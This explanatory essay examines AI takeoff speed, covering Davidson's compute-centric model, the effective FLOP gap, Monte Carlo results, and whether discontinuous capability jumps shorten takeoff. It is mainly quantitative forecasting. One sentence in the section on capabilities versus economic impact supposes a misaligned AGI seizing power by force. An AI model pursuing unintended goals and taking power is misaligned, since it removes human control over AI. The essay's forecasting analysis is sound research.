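# Discontinuous jumps in AI capabilities and estimates of takeoff speed

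## What takeoff speed and a discontinuous jump mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it or, on another definition, from matching people to far surpassing them. In published scenarios, it lasts anywhere from minutes to centuries. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, simulated AI improving smoothly as computing power and research effort grow, and estimated a median takeoff length of about three years.

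A reader commenting on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that introduced the work, noted that only one of the report's listed limitations, the chance of a discontinuous jump in AI capabilities, seemed to point toward a faster takeoff. The reader asked whether someone who thinks a jump unlikely should therefore expect a slower takeoff than the model predicts. That depends partly on whether the estimate already includes an allowance for jumps, which a sceptic could remove. Davidson replied that his simulations contain no such jumps, so adjusting for them "would only make takeoff faster". Whether he is right depends on what "takeoff" and "jump" mean, since sudden progress before takeoff begins may bring takeoff forward without shortening it.

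### Where the clock starts and stops

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to rise from one stated level of capability to another. Writers have picked different levels.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that radically surpasses people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

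Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. In the historical series that Davidson uses in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the shortest doubling time is 15 years, so even a four-year doubling would be unprecedented. Davidson also turns the test into a ratio between one doubling time and the next, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2.

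Davidson's own measure of takeoff speed is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. Even plumbing includes some, such as working out what is wrong and choosing a repair. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. Davidson concedes that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so 20% represents about $10 trillion a year.

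"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI can take on the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could do a firm's accounts only after a decade of reorganisation does not qualify.

Davidson also distinguishes performing tasks from automating them. Suppose one AI system can do half of all cognitive tasks, but the world has only enough chips to run a single copy. AI can then readily perform 50% of tasks but not automate that many, because one copy cannot do the work of millions of people. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together. His takeoff ends slightly later, when there is also enough computing power to replace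 everyone who does those tasks with AI.

Bostrom therefore starts measuring at about the point where Davidson stops. AI could take ten years to go from 20% of tasks to 100% and then reach superintelligence in a week, which would be a slow takeoff by Davidson's measure and a very fast one by Bostrom's. Davidson focuses on the earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about that period.

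Newer forecasts use other milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, a milestone it calls the "Automated Coder", and when superintelligence will arrive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, uses the same group's figure of 18 months, at full speed, to go from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This figure and Davidson's three years cover different intervals, so neither refutes the other.

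Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a forecast of very early AGI may be consistent with gradual progress afterward to much more capable systems.

### What AI could do and what it has changed

Davidson measures what AI could do if organisations chose to use it, while Christiano measures what AI has done to the economy. Davidson calls the first capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff, and he describes how either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might hold capable AI back for decades, so that the world changed slowly despite a fast capabilities takeoff. Or rules might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, seized power by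 force, making the impact sudden even if capabilities had grown gradually. If developers align AGI, Davidson weakly expects impact to lag behind capabilities. AI might take perhaps three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from being used in 20% of tasks to being used in more than 95%.

Output is the easier of the two to measure, because national statisticians already count it, whereas nobody can yet measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. But output is a lagging and sometimes misleading sign of capability, since producing things like houses takes land, timber and machines as well as cognitive labour. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold while technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. The 2026 review adds that the measures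 diverge if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. Outsiders might then see little of the progress until the developers release them.

Davidson's measure is more useful for studying jumps in capabilities, so from here on "takeoff" means the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%, unless otherwise stated.

### What counts as a jump

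A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for such events. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

size of jump in years = (progress since the last measurement ÷ previous progress per year) − years since the last measurement

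Suppose the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been two units a year. A new invention now reaches 800 units. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend and large if it is at least 100 years ahead. Davidson adopts the ten-year threshold.

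Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one step scores zero. That doesn't count as a jump, however startling the step looked at the time. The researchers also judged whether each apparent jump broke with a clear earlier trend. Where the data were sparse or noisy, a point above the trend line might show only that the line was a poor estimate.

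A jump is always a jump in a particular measure. A new cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton cleaned per worker far above its trend while barely changing the price of cotton. Similarly, a language model might improve only slightly on a test of accuracy but become reliable enough, with that small gain, to take over a large amount of office work.

People often use "jump" for three other things.

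AI progress can be steep but smooth. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours. Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even if AI progress has no discontinuities. In this debate, a continuous model is one in which capabilities rise smoothly with inputs such as computing power and research, however steeply. Because the word "continuous" has caused confusion, *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* proposes replacing it with "historical", since the real question is whether future progress will resemble past progress.

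A discontinuous jump differs from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A jump raises the level of capability at once, and progress may then return to its old pace. A lasting increase in the rate doesn't raise the level immediately, but each later year brings more progress than the years before the change did. The two can occur together, and they can be hard to tell apart with few measurements.

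The last is a sudden effect on the world from smooth technical progress, which *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes. If AI drives 1% of the economy at first, and that part quadruples every year while the rest stays constant, total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after rising by less than two-thirds over the previous three. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, and output only seemed to explode because that part had become a large enough share of the total to notice.

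### Four invented histories

The table applies the definitions to four made-up cases. The percentages are the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate.

| History | Time from 20% to 100% | Jump of more than ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady doubling.** The share doubles every four months, as it has for the past three years. | About nine months | No |
| **One leap.** The share rises one point a year, except for a single year in which it goes from 40% to 56%. | 65 years | Yes, of 15 years |
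| **New pace.** The share rises two points a year until it reaches 20%, and ten points a year from then on. | 8 years | No |
| **Lifted ban.** The share rises five points a year while the law keeps AI out of most workplaces. The ban ends when the share is 90%, and world output doubles within a year. | 16 years | No |

Steady doubling makes takeoff fast without a jump. Every measurement falls on the established trend, so the formula gives a jump of zero each time, but AI still goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in less than a year.

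The "One leap" scenario has a discontinuous jump but a slow takeoff. Its exceptional year brings 16 points of progress, which would ordinarily take 16 years, so the jump puts progress 15 years ahead of schedule. Without the jump, the takeoff would have lasted 80 years.

In the new-pace history, the first year after the change brings five years of progress at the old rate. The formula gives a jump of four years, well under the threshold. After two such measurements in a row, AI Impacts would normally recognise a new trend and measure later progress against it. But if measurements are sparse, a change of pace can look like a jump. If the first measurement after the change came four years later, the gain would be 40 points, or 20 years of progress at the old rate, and the formula would give a jump of 16 years.

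The example of the lifted ban shows that AI's capabilities and its economic impact can grow at different rates. AI improves at a constant rate for 16 years, but it has little effect on output until the law changes, and then a very large one. If output had been growing at its usual few percent a year until then, this takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test.

### Effective compute, orders of magnitude and Monte Carlo

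Davidson's model tracks the resources that go into training AI and uses them to calculate the share of tasks.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so Davidson multiplies physical compute by the quality of the algorithms and calls the product effective compute. If the algorithms of 2025 make each operation do the work that ten did in 2020, then a training run with 2025 algorithms has ten times the effective compute of an equally large run with the older ones. For the largest training run at any moment, three factors multiply together:

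effective compute = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute can rise because researchers find better algorithms, chips get cheaper, or a company spends more. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add.

Because the quantities are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. Davidson's central guess is that training AGI takes four OOMs more effective compute than training AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls this distance the effective FLOP gap and thinks anything from about one to about eight OOMs is plausible.

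The ten-year threshold for a "substantial" jump is demanding compared with the size of the gap. Davidson estimates that human investment alone, without AI helping in the research, would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year on average during takeoff. Ten years at that rate would add five orders of magnitude, more than his whole central gap. A six-year jump would fall well short of the threshold but would still take AI three-quarters of the way from 20% of tasks to AGI. Estimates of the probability of a substantial jump therefore leave out smaller jumps that could shorten takeoff considerably.

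A Monte Carlo analysis handles uncertain inputs by running a model thousands of times. The forecaster gives each input a range of possible values and specifies how likely each value is, and a computer draws a value for every input at random on each run. If a tenth of the runs give a takeoff shorter than some figure, that figure is the tenth percentile of the results. The spread of results shows how much uncertainty about the inputs matters, but only for inputs that the model includes. Some of Davidson's random draws combine a small gap with rapid growth in spending, and in those runs AI goes from 20% of tasks to all of them within months. No draw can produce a jump that breaks from the model's smooth path, because the equations don't allow for one.

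## How a model without jumps arrives at a takeoff time

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective FLOP gap by the rate at which the effective compute used in the largest training run grows over time.

takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ growth of effective compute

With the gap in orders of magnitude and the growth in orders of magnitude a year, the result comes out in years. The growth is the sum of three rates:

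growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending on the largest run

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and some weaker AI would take 10³⁰, six OOMs less. If spending grows at 30% a year and hardware and software (the quality of the algorithms that train AI) at 40% each, effective compute grows at 110% a year. With continuous compounding, that is about half an OOM a year, so the six OOMs take about 13 years.

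The method extends Open Philanthropy's earlier "biological anchors" report, in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI. She then forecast when a training run would use that much. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and calculated the time between reaching the two thresholds.

The division doesn't account for whether the world has enough chips to run the AI after training it. This rarely matters, because training an AI takes far more compute than running it. On Davidson's best guesses, AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, and the world could run about ten trillion copies by the time it trained the first one. Chips for running AI could become scarce only if training AGI turned out to take little compute.

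### Evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

In 2023 nobody had trained either of the two systems that define the gap, so Davidson had to estimate its size indirectly. Comparisons between brains point to a small gap, and the uneven performance of AI across tasks points to a large one.

The compute needed for AGI limits how large the gap can be. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson's median estimate for AGI was 10³⁶, a difference of under 12 OOMs. Davidson also judged that an AI trained with 300 times as much compute as the largest run could still do less than 20% of tasks, which leaves at most nine OOMs for the gap. If AGI needs less compute, the gap must be smaller too. The best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* falls to two or three OOMs if AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rises to five or six if it takes 10³⁸ or more.

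Language models offer a more direct comparison. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and better algorithms added perhaps another factor of three, so the two systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude apart. Davidson guessed that going from 20% of language tasks to all of them would take about two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude. He then lowered the estimate to four because researchers had since found a more efficient way to divide compute between model size and training data. He raised it back to about five because work in general is more varied than work with language.

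Another estimate comes from test scores. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the performance of GPT models on a set of benchmarks. In his projection, the models pass 90% on the easiest benchmark four or five OOMs before they do on the hardest. Davidson reduced this to three OOMs to account for more efficient training, then added two because work tasks differ more than benchmarks do, which again gives five. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both draw on the same family of models and depend on rough adjustments.

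Some kinds of training also take much more compute than others. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as the first GPT model (139 million versus 117 million), but training it took about four OOMs more compute. If some jobs need training by trial and error, as AlphaStar did, while others need only text prediction, that difference alone could push the gap above four OOMs.

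Differences in task length could widen the gap further. Cotra's "horizon length" is how long an AI must work on an exercise before its trainers can tell whether a change to the model has helped. A month-long exercise is about five OOMs longer than a ten-second one. If AI could learn a fifth of all tasks from short exercises but needed month-long ones for the rest, the gap would be more than five OOMs. Davidson gives this argument little weight, partly because it is debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept.

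Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and IQ that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points. Making an AI model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much training compute, so two OOMs of compute would correspond to raising IQ from 45 to 155. That seems enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to performing nearly all of them. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size, gives a similar gap of one or two OOMs.

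The estimate from human brain sizes extrapolates far beyond their narrow range and treats intelligence as a single quantity. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. With similar special strengths, AI may be doing a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest. Davidson therefore raises the estimate to two or three orders of magnitude.

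The difficulty of automating part of a job also suggests a smaller gap. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks in the economy and every job combines 90 of them. Suppose also that it doesn't make sense for firms to automate part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI will then be of little use anywhere until it can do most of the 100 tasks, and soon afterwards it will be able to do every job completely. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens this effect.

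The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | What it implies for the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train AGI | Upper limit | 5 |
| Differences between tasks (benchmarks, AlphaStar) | About 5 OOMs, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Weakness of the AI of the time | Lower limit on where the gap begins | 3 |
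| Progress within one kind of task (GPT-2 to GPT-3) | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

Four OOMs is a judgement that balances these considerations. Across the range from one to eight OOMs, the takeoff time varies from two years to sixteen at a rate of half an OOM a year.

### Eight years from human investment alone

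Davidson's toy calculation leaves out any help from AI, as if companies kept building better systems but used them only for demonstrations.

Investment nevertheless speeds up, because Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to the value of advanced AI. He guesses that worldwide spending on AI chips will then double about every three years, based on the growth of the semiconductor industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. FLOP per dollar will also double about every three years at first, and software about every 2.2 years. As hardware progress picks up, the combined growth from these three sources comes to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

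The hardware and software figures are based on past returns to research. In Davidson's fit to historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research goes with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, the figure is about 1.25 doublings. Hardware progress accelerates slowly after "wake-up", the point when AI investment starts growing faster, because the new spending is small at first compared with the cumulative total. If annual spending on hardware research starts growing at 17% a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year.

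A developer can also put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single training run. While that share is rising, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Growth drops back to 0.4 OOMs a year once the share reaches its ceiling.

In the central case, the rising share of chips covers one of the four OOMs. At 0.4 OOMs a year, the remaining three take about 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight, so the average speed over the whole gap is about half an OOM a year. If the gap were only two OOMs, the rising share would cover half of it and takeoff would last two or three years, less than half as long. Cotra projects slower growth in the same three factors, starting at 0.36 OOMs a year and later falling to 0.26. At those rates, a gap of four OOMs would take 11 to 16 years to cross.

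### Five years with help from AI

The Full Takeoff Model replaces the toy calculation with a simulation of the world economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three core equations, for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. Each combines human labour, physical capital and AI, and the results determine how much capital and compute are available at the next step.

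At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can perform. With best-guess inputs, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP, both measured at 2020 efficiency. AI then takes over those tasks, which speeds up output and research and makes the next training run larger than it would otherwise be.

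The full model includes obstacles that the toy calculation leaves out, such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it, and the tendency of researchers to duplicate one another's work as their numbers grow. Before automation is included, these obstacles lengthen the best-guess takeoff from eight years to about twelve.

Automation then brings it down to about five. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Running many more AIs than there were human workers raises output further, up to a limit that depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the work. Under Davidson's best guess about those bottlenecks, the limit is 1/(1 − *x*)³.

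| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These are immediate gains, and for research they shrink as the easier discoveries run out. They also start small and grow large only late in takeoff, so the average speed-up across the whole gap is about 2.5 times. Equipment limits the gains further. Davidson roughly guesses that even unlimited AGIs would make hardware research at most about 100 times faster, because the researchers would be waiting for machines. Software research is limited by the compute available for experiments.

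### Three years in the Monte Carlo analysis

The five-year figure comes from a single run with the most likely value of each input. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis used 10,000 runs. Readers can try their own inputs in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website from Epoch AI, the research group that coded the model and ran the simulations.

Most inputs have a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each interval, draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is equally likely. Davidson took the compute needed for AGI from Cotra's distribution, but raised it by a factor of ten because full AGI is a harder target than the one Cotra used. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more compute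 than evolution did.

The inputs in each draw are correlated. If investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. When AGI takes a lot of compute, the gap tends to be wide and investment tends to grow more slowly. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme results too common. But every input has to fall between its conservative and aggressive values, which has the opposite effect.

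Some combinations of inputs contradict what people could see in 2023. If AGI needs little compute and the gap is wide, AI with modest abilities must already exist. Davidson therefore redrew every input except the AGI requirement whenever the inputs implied that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removes many wide gaps and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens the median takeoff to about four years.

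The median takeoff time falls by one more year, to about three years, because in many runs of the model AI research is easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research, so progress is fast from the start of takeoff.

The table gives the full results of this analysis and of a second one, in which the median compute requirement for AGI is about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Both analyses leave out runs in which AI can't automate all cognitive tasks by 2100.

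| Percentile | Takeoff in years, main analysis | Takeoff in years, AGI easier to train |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 20 |

In the main analysis, the middle 80% of runs give takeoff times from under ten months to more than twelve years. The median also differs between versions of the model, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years for the version it documents. When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the compute needed for AGI affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap, and the evidence is weakest for these two inputs.

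*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same model, also simplifies the calculation to the size of the gap divided by the rate of crossing it. In the median case, a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) crossed at 1.3 OOMs a year takes about three years. In the conservative case, a gap of eight OOMs crossed at half an OOM a year takes 16 years.

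### Which of the 2023 values are out of date

Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. The most important is the growth rate of effective compute before takeoff, which the model originally set at about 2.5-fold a year. By early 2025, the physical compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency was growing about threefold a year, which means it doubled in less than eight months. Together, these amount to growth in effective compute of about twelvefold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Davidson had deliberately assumed that software for AGI would double in quality only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years.

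Investment has also grown faster than the model predicted. Davidson put annual investment in AI hardware and software at tens of billions of dollars, and assumed the world would wake up to AI when it could automate about 6% of tasks, which happened in the mid-2030s in the best-guess run. Investment reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2025. The figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest training run was out of date even sooner, since GPT-4, released in 2023, used about ten times as much.

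The rule for discarding draws also needs revision. It rejects any draw in which AI can already automate more than 5% of AI research. That was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2024 plausible estimates ran from 1% to 10%, and AI has improved a great deal since.

These changes don't all shorten takeoff. At 1.1 OOMs a year, a gap of four OOMs would take less than four years without help from AI, compared with eight in the toy calculation. If AGI needs less compute than Davidson supposed, the better guide is the right-hand column of the table above, where the median is 1.7 years. But part of the recent growth has come from putting more of the world's chips into single training runs, which can't continue indefinitely. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still rise by three or four OOMs, and expected that room to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030. The more of it developers use before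 AI reaches 20% of tasks, the less they will have left for takeoff.

There is no better figure for the gap, because nobody has measured the share of tasks that AI could readily perform.

### How a smooth model produces takeoffs of under a year

In the main analysis, the tenth percentile for takeoff time is 0.8 years and the twentieth is 1.2 years, so takeoff lasts less than a year in roughly 15% of the runs, even though none of them involves a jump.

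In most of these runs, the gap is narrow and the largest training run has plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose the gap is one OOM, and the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips when AI reaches 20% of tasks. A developer can then cross the whole gap by raising its share to 10%, without better chips or algorithms. How long that takes depends on how fast the developer can buy or rent existing chips. Better algorithms, cheaper hardware, and AI that already does much of the work of AI research shorten the time further. In the aggressive case in the slides, effective compute grows by two OOMs a year, which crosses a gap of one OOM in six months.

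The two conditions tend to occur together. If AGI is easy to train, the gap can't be wide, because AI is already close to AGI. The first AI that can perform 20% of tasks also arrives early, before developers have devoted much of the world's hardware to a single run. If AGI is hard to train, developers will probably have reached the limit on the share of hardware they can devote to one run before takeoff begins, and they must cross a wider gap with slower sources of growth.

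A very narrow gap would look like a jump if progress were measured by the number of tasks AI can do. Suppose AI's share of cognitive tasks had been rising by two percentage points a year, and then went from 20% to 100% in six months. The 80-point gain equals 40 years of progress at the old rate, so the AI Impacts formula gives a jump of 39.5 years. Effective compute would have kept growing along the same smooth path, but AI would have reached a range where a little more compute greatly increases what it can do.

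The Monte Carlo runs with narrow gaps therefore already allow for one kind of near-jump. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for jumps will count this kind twice unless they exclude it. Davidson's later adjustment covers only jumps that a narrow gap can't represent.

### The assumption that excludes other jumps

Davidson lists among the model's limitations the assumption that AI capabilities "improve continuously with additional inputs". This assumption enters the simulation in two places. First, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises gradually from one level to the next as effective compute increases. Second, effective compute itself grows gradually, because each of its three factors depends on accumulated research or on spending that expands at a limited rate.

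The model's one abrupt event comes when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. The world "wakes up" and the growth rates of investment change immediately. This is a lasting change of pace rather than a jump, and it happens before takeoff starts at 20%.

The assumption rules out a single discovery that makes algorithms a thousand times more efficient overnight, since software in the model improves only as fast as accumulated research allows. It also rules out a sudden leap partway through the gap, such as AI going from 30% of tasks to 90% after a small increase in compute when the whole gap is six OOMs. The framework has developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current kinds of systems, so it also excludes an entirely new method whose abilities are unrelated to the compute that older methods needed.

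## Whether allowing for jumps makes takeoff faster or slower

In a comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a reader asked whether people who think discontinuous jumps are unlikely should expect a slower takeoff than the model estimates. Davidson replied that they should not, because the Monte Carlo analysis already leaves out such jumps. By this reasoning, someone who gives jumps no probability should keep the model's estimate of takeoff time, and everyone else should shorten it.

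This answers the question for the simulations but not for Davidson's personal forecast. Davidson gives about a 25% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, or about 15% if AI progress has no discontinuities. Most of the difference comes from an allowance for jumps that he made after running the model. A sceptic about jumps should remove that allowance, and would then expect a slower takeoff than Davidson does, but not a slower one than in the simulations.

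The reader may instead have meant that if the chance of a jump is the model's only limitation that points toward a faster takeoff, someone who dismisses jumps has only slowing corrections left to make. Davidson thinks delays in deploying AI and other practical frictions generally make takeoff about 30% longer. Someone who accepts that correction and rejects jumps should therefore expect a longer takeoff than the Monte Carlo median. Davidson replied that the model is also biased toward slow takeoff in ways the reader hadn't counted. The net correction depends on all of these, but one can work out separately which way jumps push the estimate.

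### The premises behind Davidson's reply

Davidson's claim that adjusting for jumps "would only make takeoff faster" needs four premises:

1. The model's path contains no jumps.
2. A jump comes on top of the model's smooth growth and replaces none of it.
3. The jump happens between 20% of tasks and 100%.
4. Everything else stays the same.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. Until the jump, effective compute grows along the path that the model predicts. Afterwards it is higher than that path by the size of the jump, and it stays higher. It must then reach the AGI requirement no later than it would have done. Takeoff starts on the same date either way, so a jump can't make it longer. For a jump that stops short of AGI:

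takeoff time ≈ (effective FLOP gap − jump) ÷ growth of effective compute

If the gap is four OOMs and growth is half an OOM a year, a two-OOM jump cuts takeoff from eight years to four. If less than two OOMs remain when the jump comes, takeoff ends immediately. Adding a jump to any of the 10,000 Monte Carlo runs either shortens that run's takeoff or leaves it unchanged, so no percentile of the distribution of takeoff lengths can rise.

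A jump may speed up takeoff and still leave it slow. At the same rate, a gap of eight OOMs takes 16 years to close, and the two-OOM jump shortens that to 12. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, likewise treats speed and continuity as separate properties.

The premise that the model's path contains no jumps is nearly true. Davidson mentions the one exception in his reply, which is the smooth but very fast transition in runs with a narrow gap. If a reader also doubts that kind of transition, discarding the runs with the narrowest gaps would lengthen the median takeoff. But that doubt would be about how similar cognitive tasks are in difficulty for AI, and someone who thinks a sudden discovery is unlikely could easily still believe that the gap is narrow.

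### Where the jump falls

A jump removes only the part of the gap that it covers. The table shows how a two-OOM jump affects a four-OOM gap if smooth growth stays at half an OOM a year.

| Position of the jump | Distance left for smooth progress | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 20% of tasks | 4 OOMs | 8 years |
| From one OOM below the 20% level to one OOM above it | 3 OOMs | 6 years |
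| Entirely between 20% and AGI | 2 OOMs | 4 years |
| From one OOM below AGI to one OOM above it | 3 OOMs | 6 years |
| Entirely above AGI | 4 OOMs | 8 years |

A jump from below the 20% level to AGI would remove the interval between them. A jump after AGI would not affect takeoff speed on Davidson's measure, but it would shorten takeoff on Bostrom's, which starts at AGI. The chance of a jump at some point in the history of AI is therefore the wrong number to use when adjusting takeoff estimates. Davidson estimates the chance of a jump "around the human range", which is closer to the right number.

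A jump that ends before AI can do 20% of tasks is harder to assess because the rate of growth may change. Takeoff still spans four OOMs, but in this example it starts four years earlier, with the chips, factories and research budgets of that earlier year.

One effect of the early start is to speed up takeoff, because developers would be using a smaller share of the world's chips for their largest training run and could raise that share more during takeoff. In the toy calculation, a tenfold rise leaves three OOMs to cross at 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes about 7.5 years. If an earlier start allowed a hundredfold rise, only two OOMs would remain, and crossing them would take five years.

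Other effects of a jump would slow takeoff. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, so spending has some time to grow before AI reaches 20%. A jump from 5% to 20% would eliminate that period, so takeoff would begin when budgets had only just started to rise, and hardware progress responds slowly to higher budgets. There would also be fewer chips to run the new AI. Davidson similarly says that if AGI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, the world may be unable to run enough copies of it to speed up research much.

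People disagree about which effects are stronger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that takeoff is likely to be slower if AGI comes soon, because less unused computing power will have built up by then. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that a slow takeoff is more likely with short timelines than with long ones. But developers who reach takeoff early may still have most of the world's chips left to draw on, and those chips are unused computing power too. Davidson's simulations can't settle the question. Takeoff is faster in them when AGI is easy to train, but those runs also tend to have narrower gaps, and a jump before takeoff doesn't narrow the gap.

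### When the measured trend already includes jumps

Allowing for jumps can also make the estimated takeoff slower if the model's growth rate comes from a record that already includes jumps. The example below uses invented numbers for illustration, except for the gap and the growth rate.

Suppose again that the gap is four OOMs and that smooth progress covers half an OOM a year. Suppose also that jumps of two OOMs happen at random, once every 20 years on average. The chance of no jump within *t* years is then e^(−*t*/20).

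If the jumps come on top of smooth progress, takeoff lasts at most eight years. There is a 67% chance that no jump arrives in that time, in which case takeoff lasts the full eight years. A jump in the first four years shortens takeoff to four years or less, and a later one ends it immediately. The mean length of takeoff falls to 6.9 years.

Suppose instead that the forecaster estimated 0.5 OOMs a year from past progress that included such jumps. A two-OOM jump every 20 years adds 0.1 OOMs a year on average, so smooth progress must have supplied only the other 0.4. Without a jump, takeoff would then last ten years. The chance of no jump in those ten years is about 61%, so the median is also ten years.

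| | No jumps | Jumps on top of the trend | Jumps inside the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth, OOMs a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average growth including jumps | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Longest possible takeoff | 8 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Median takeoff | 8 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Mean takeoff | 8 years | 6.9 years | 8.4 years |
| Chance of more than 8 years | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Chance of 5 years or less | 0% | 22% | 22% |

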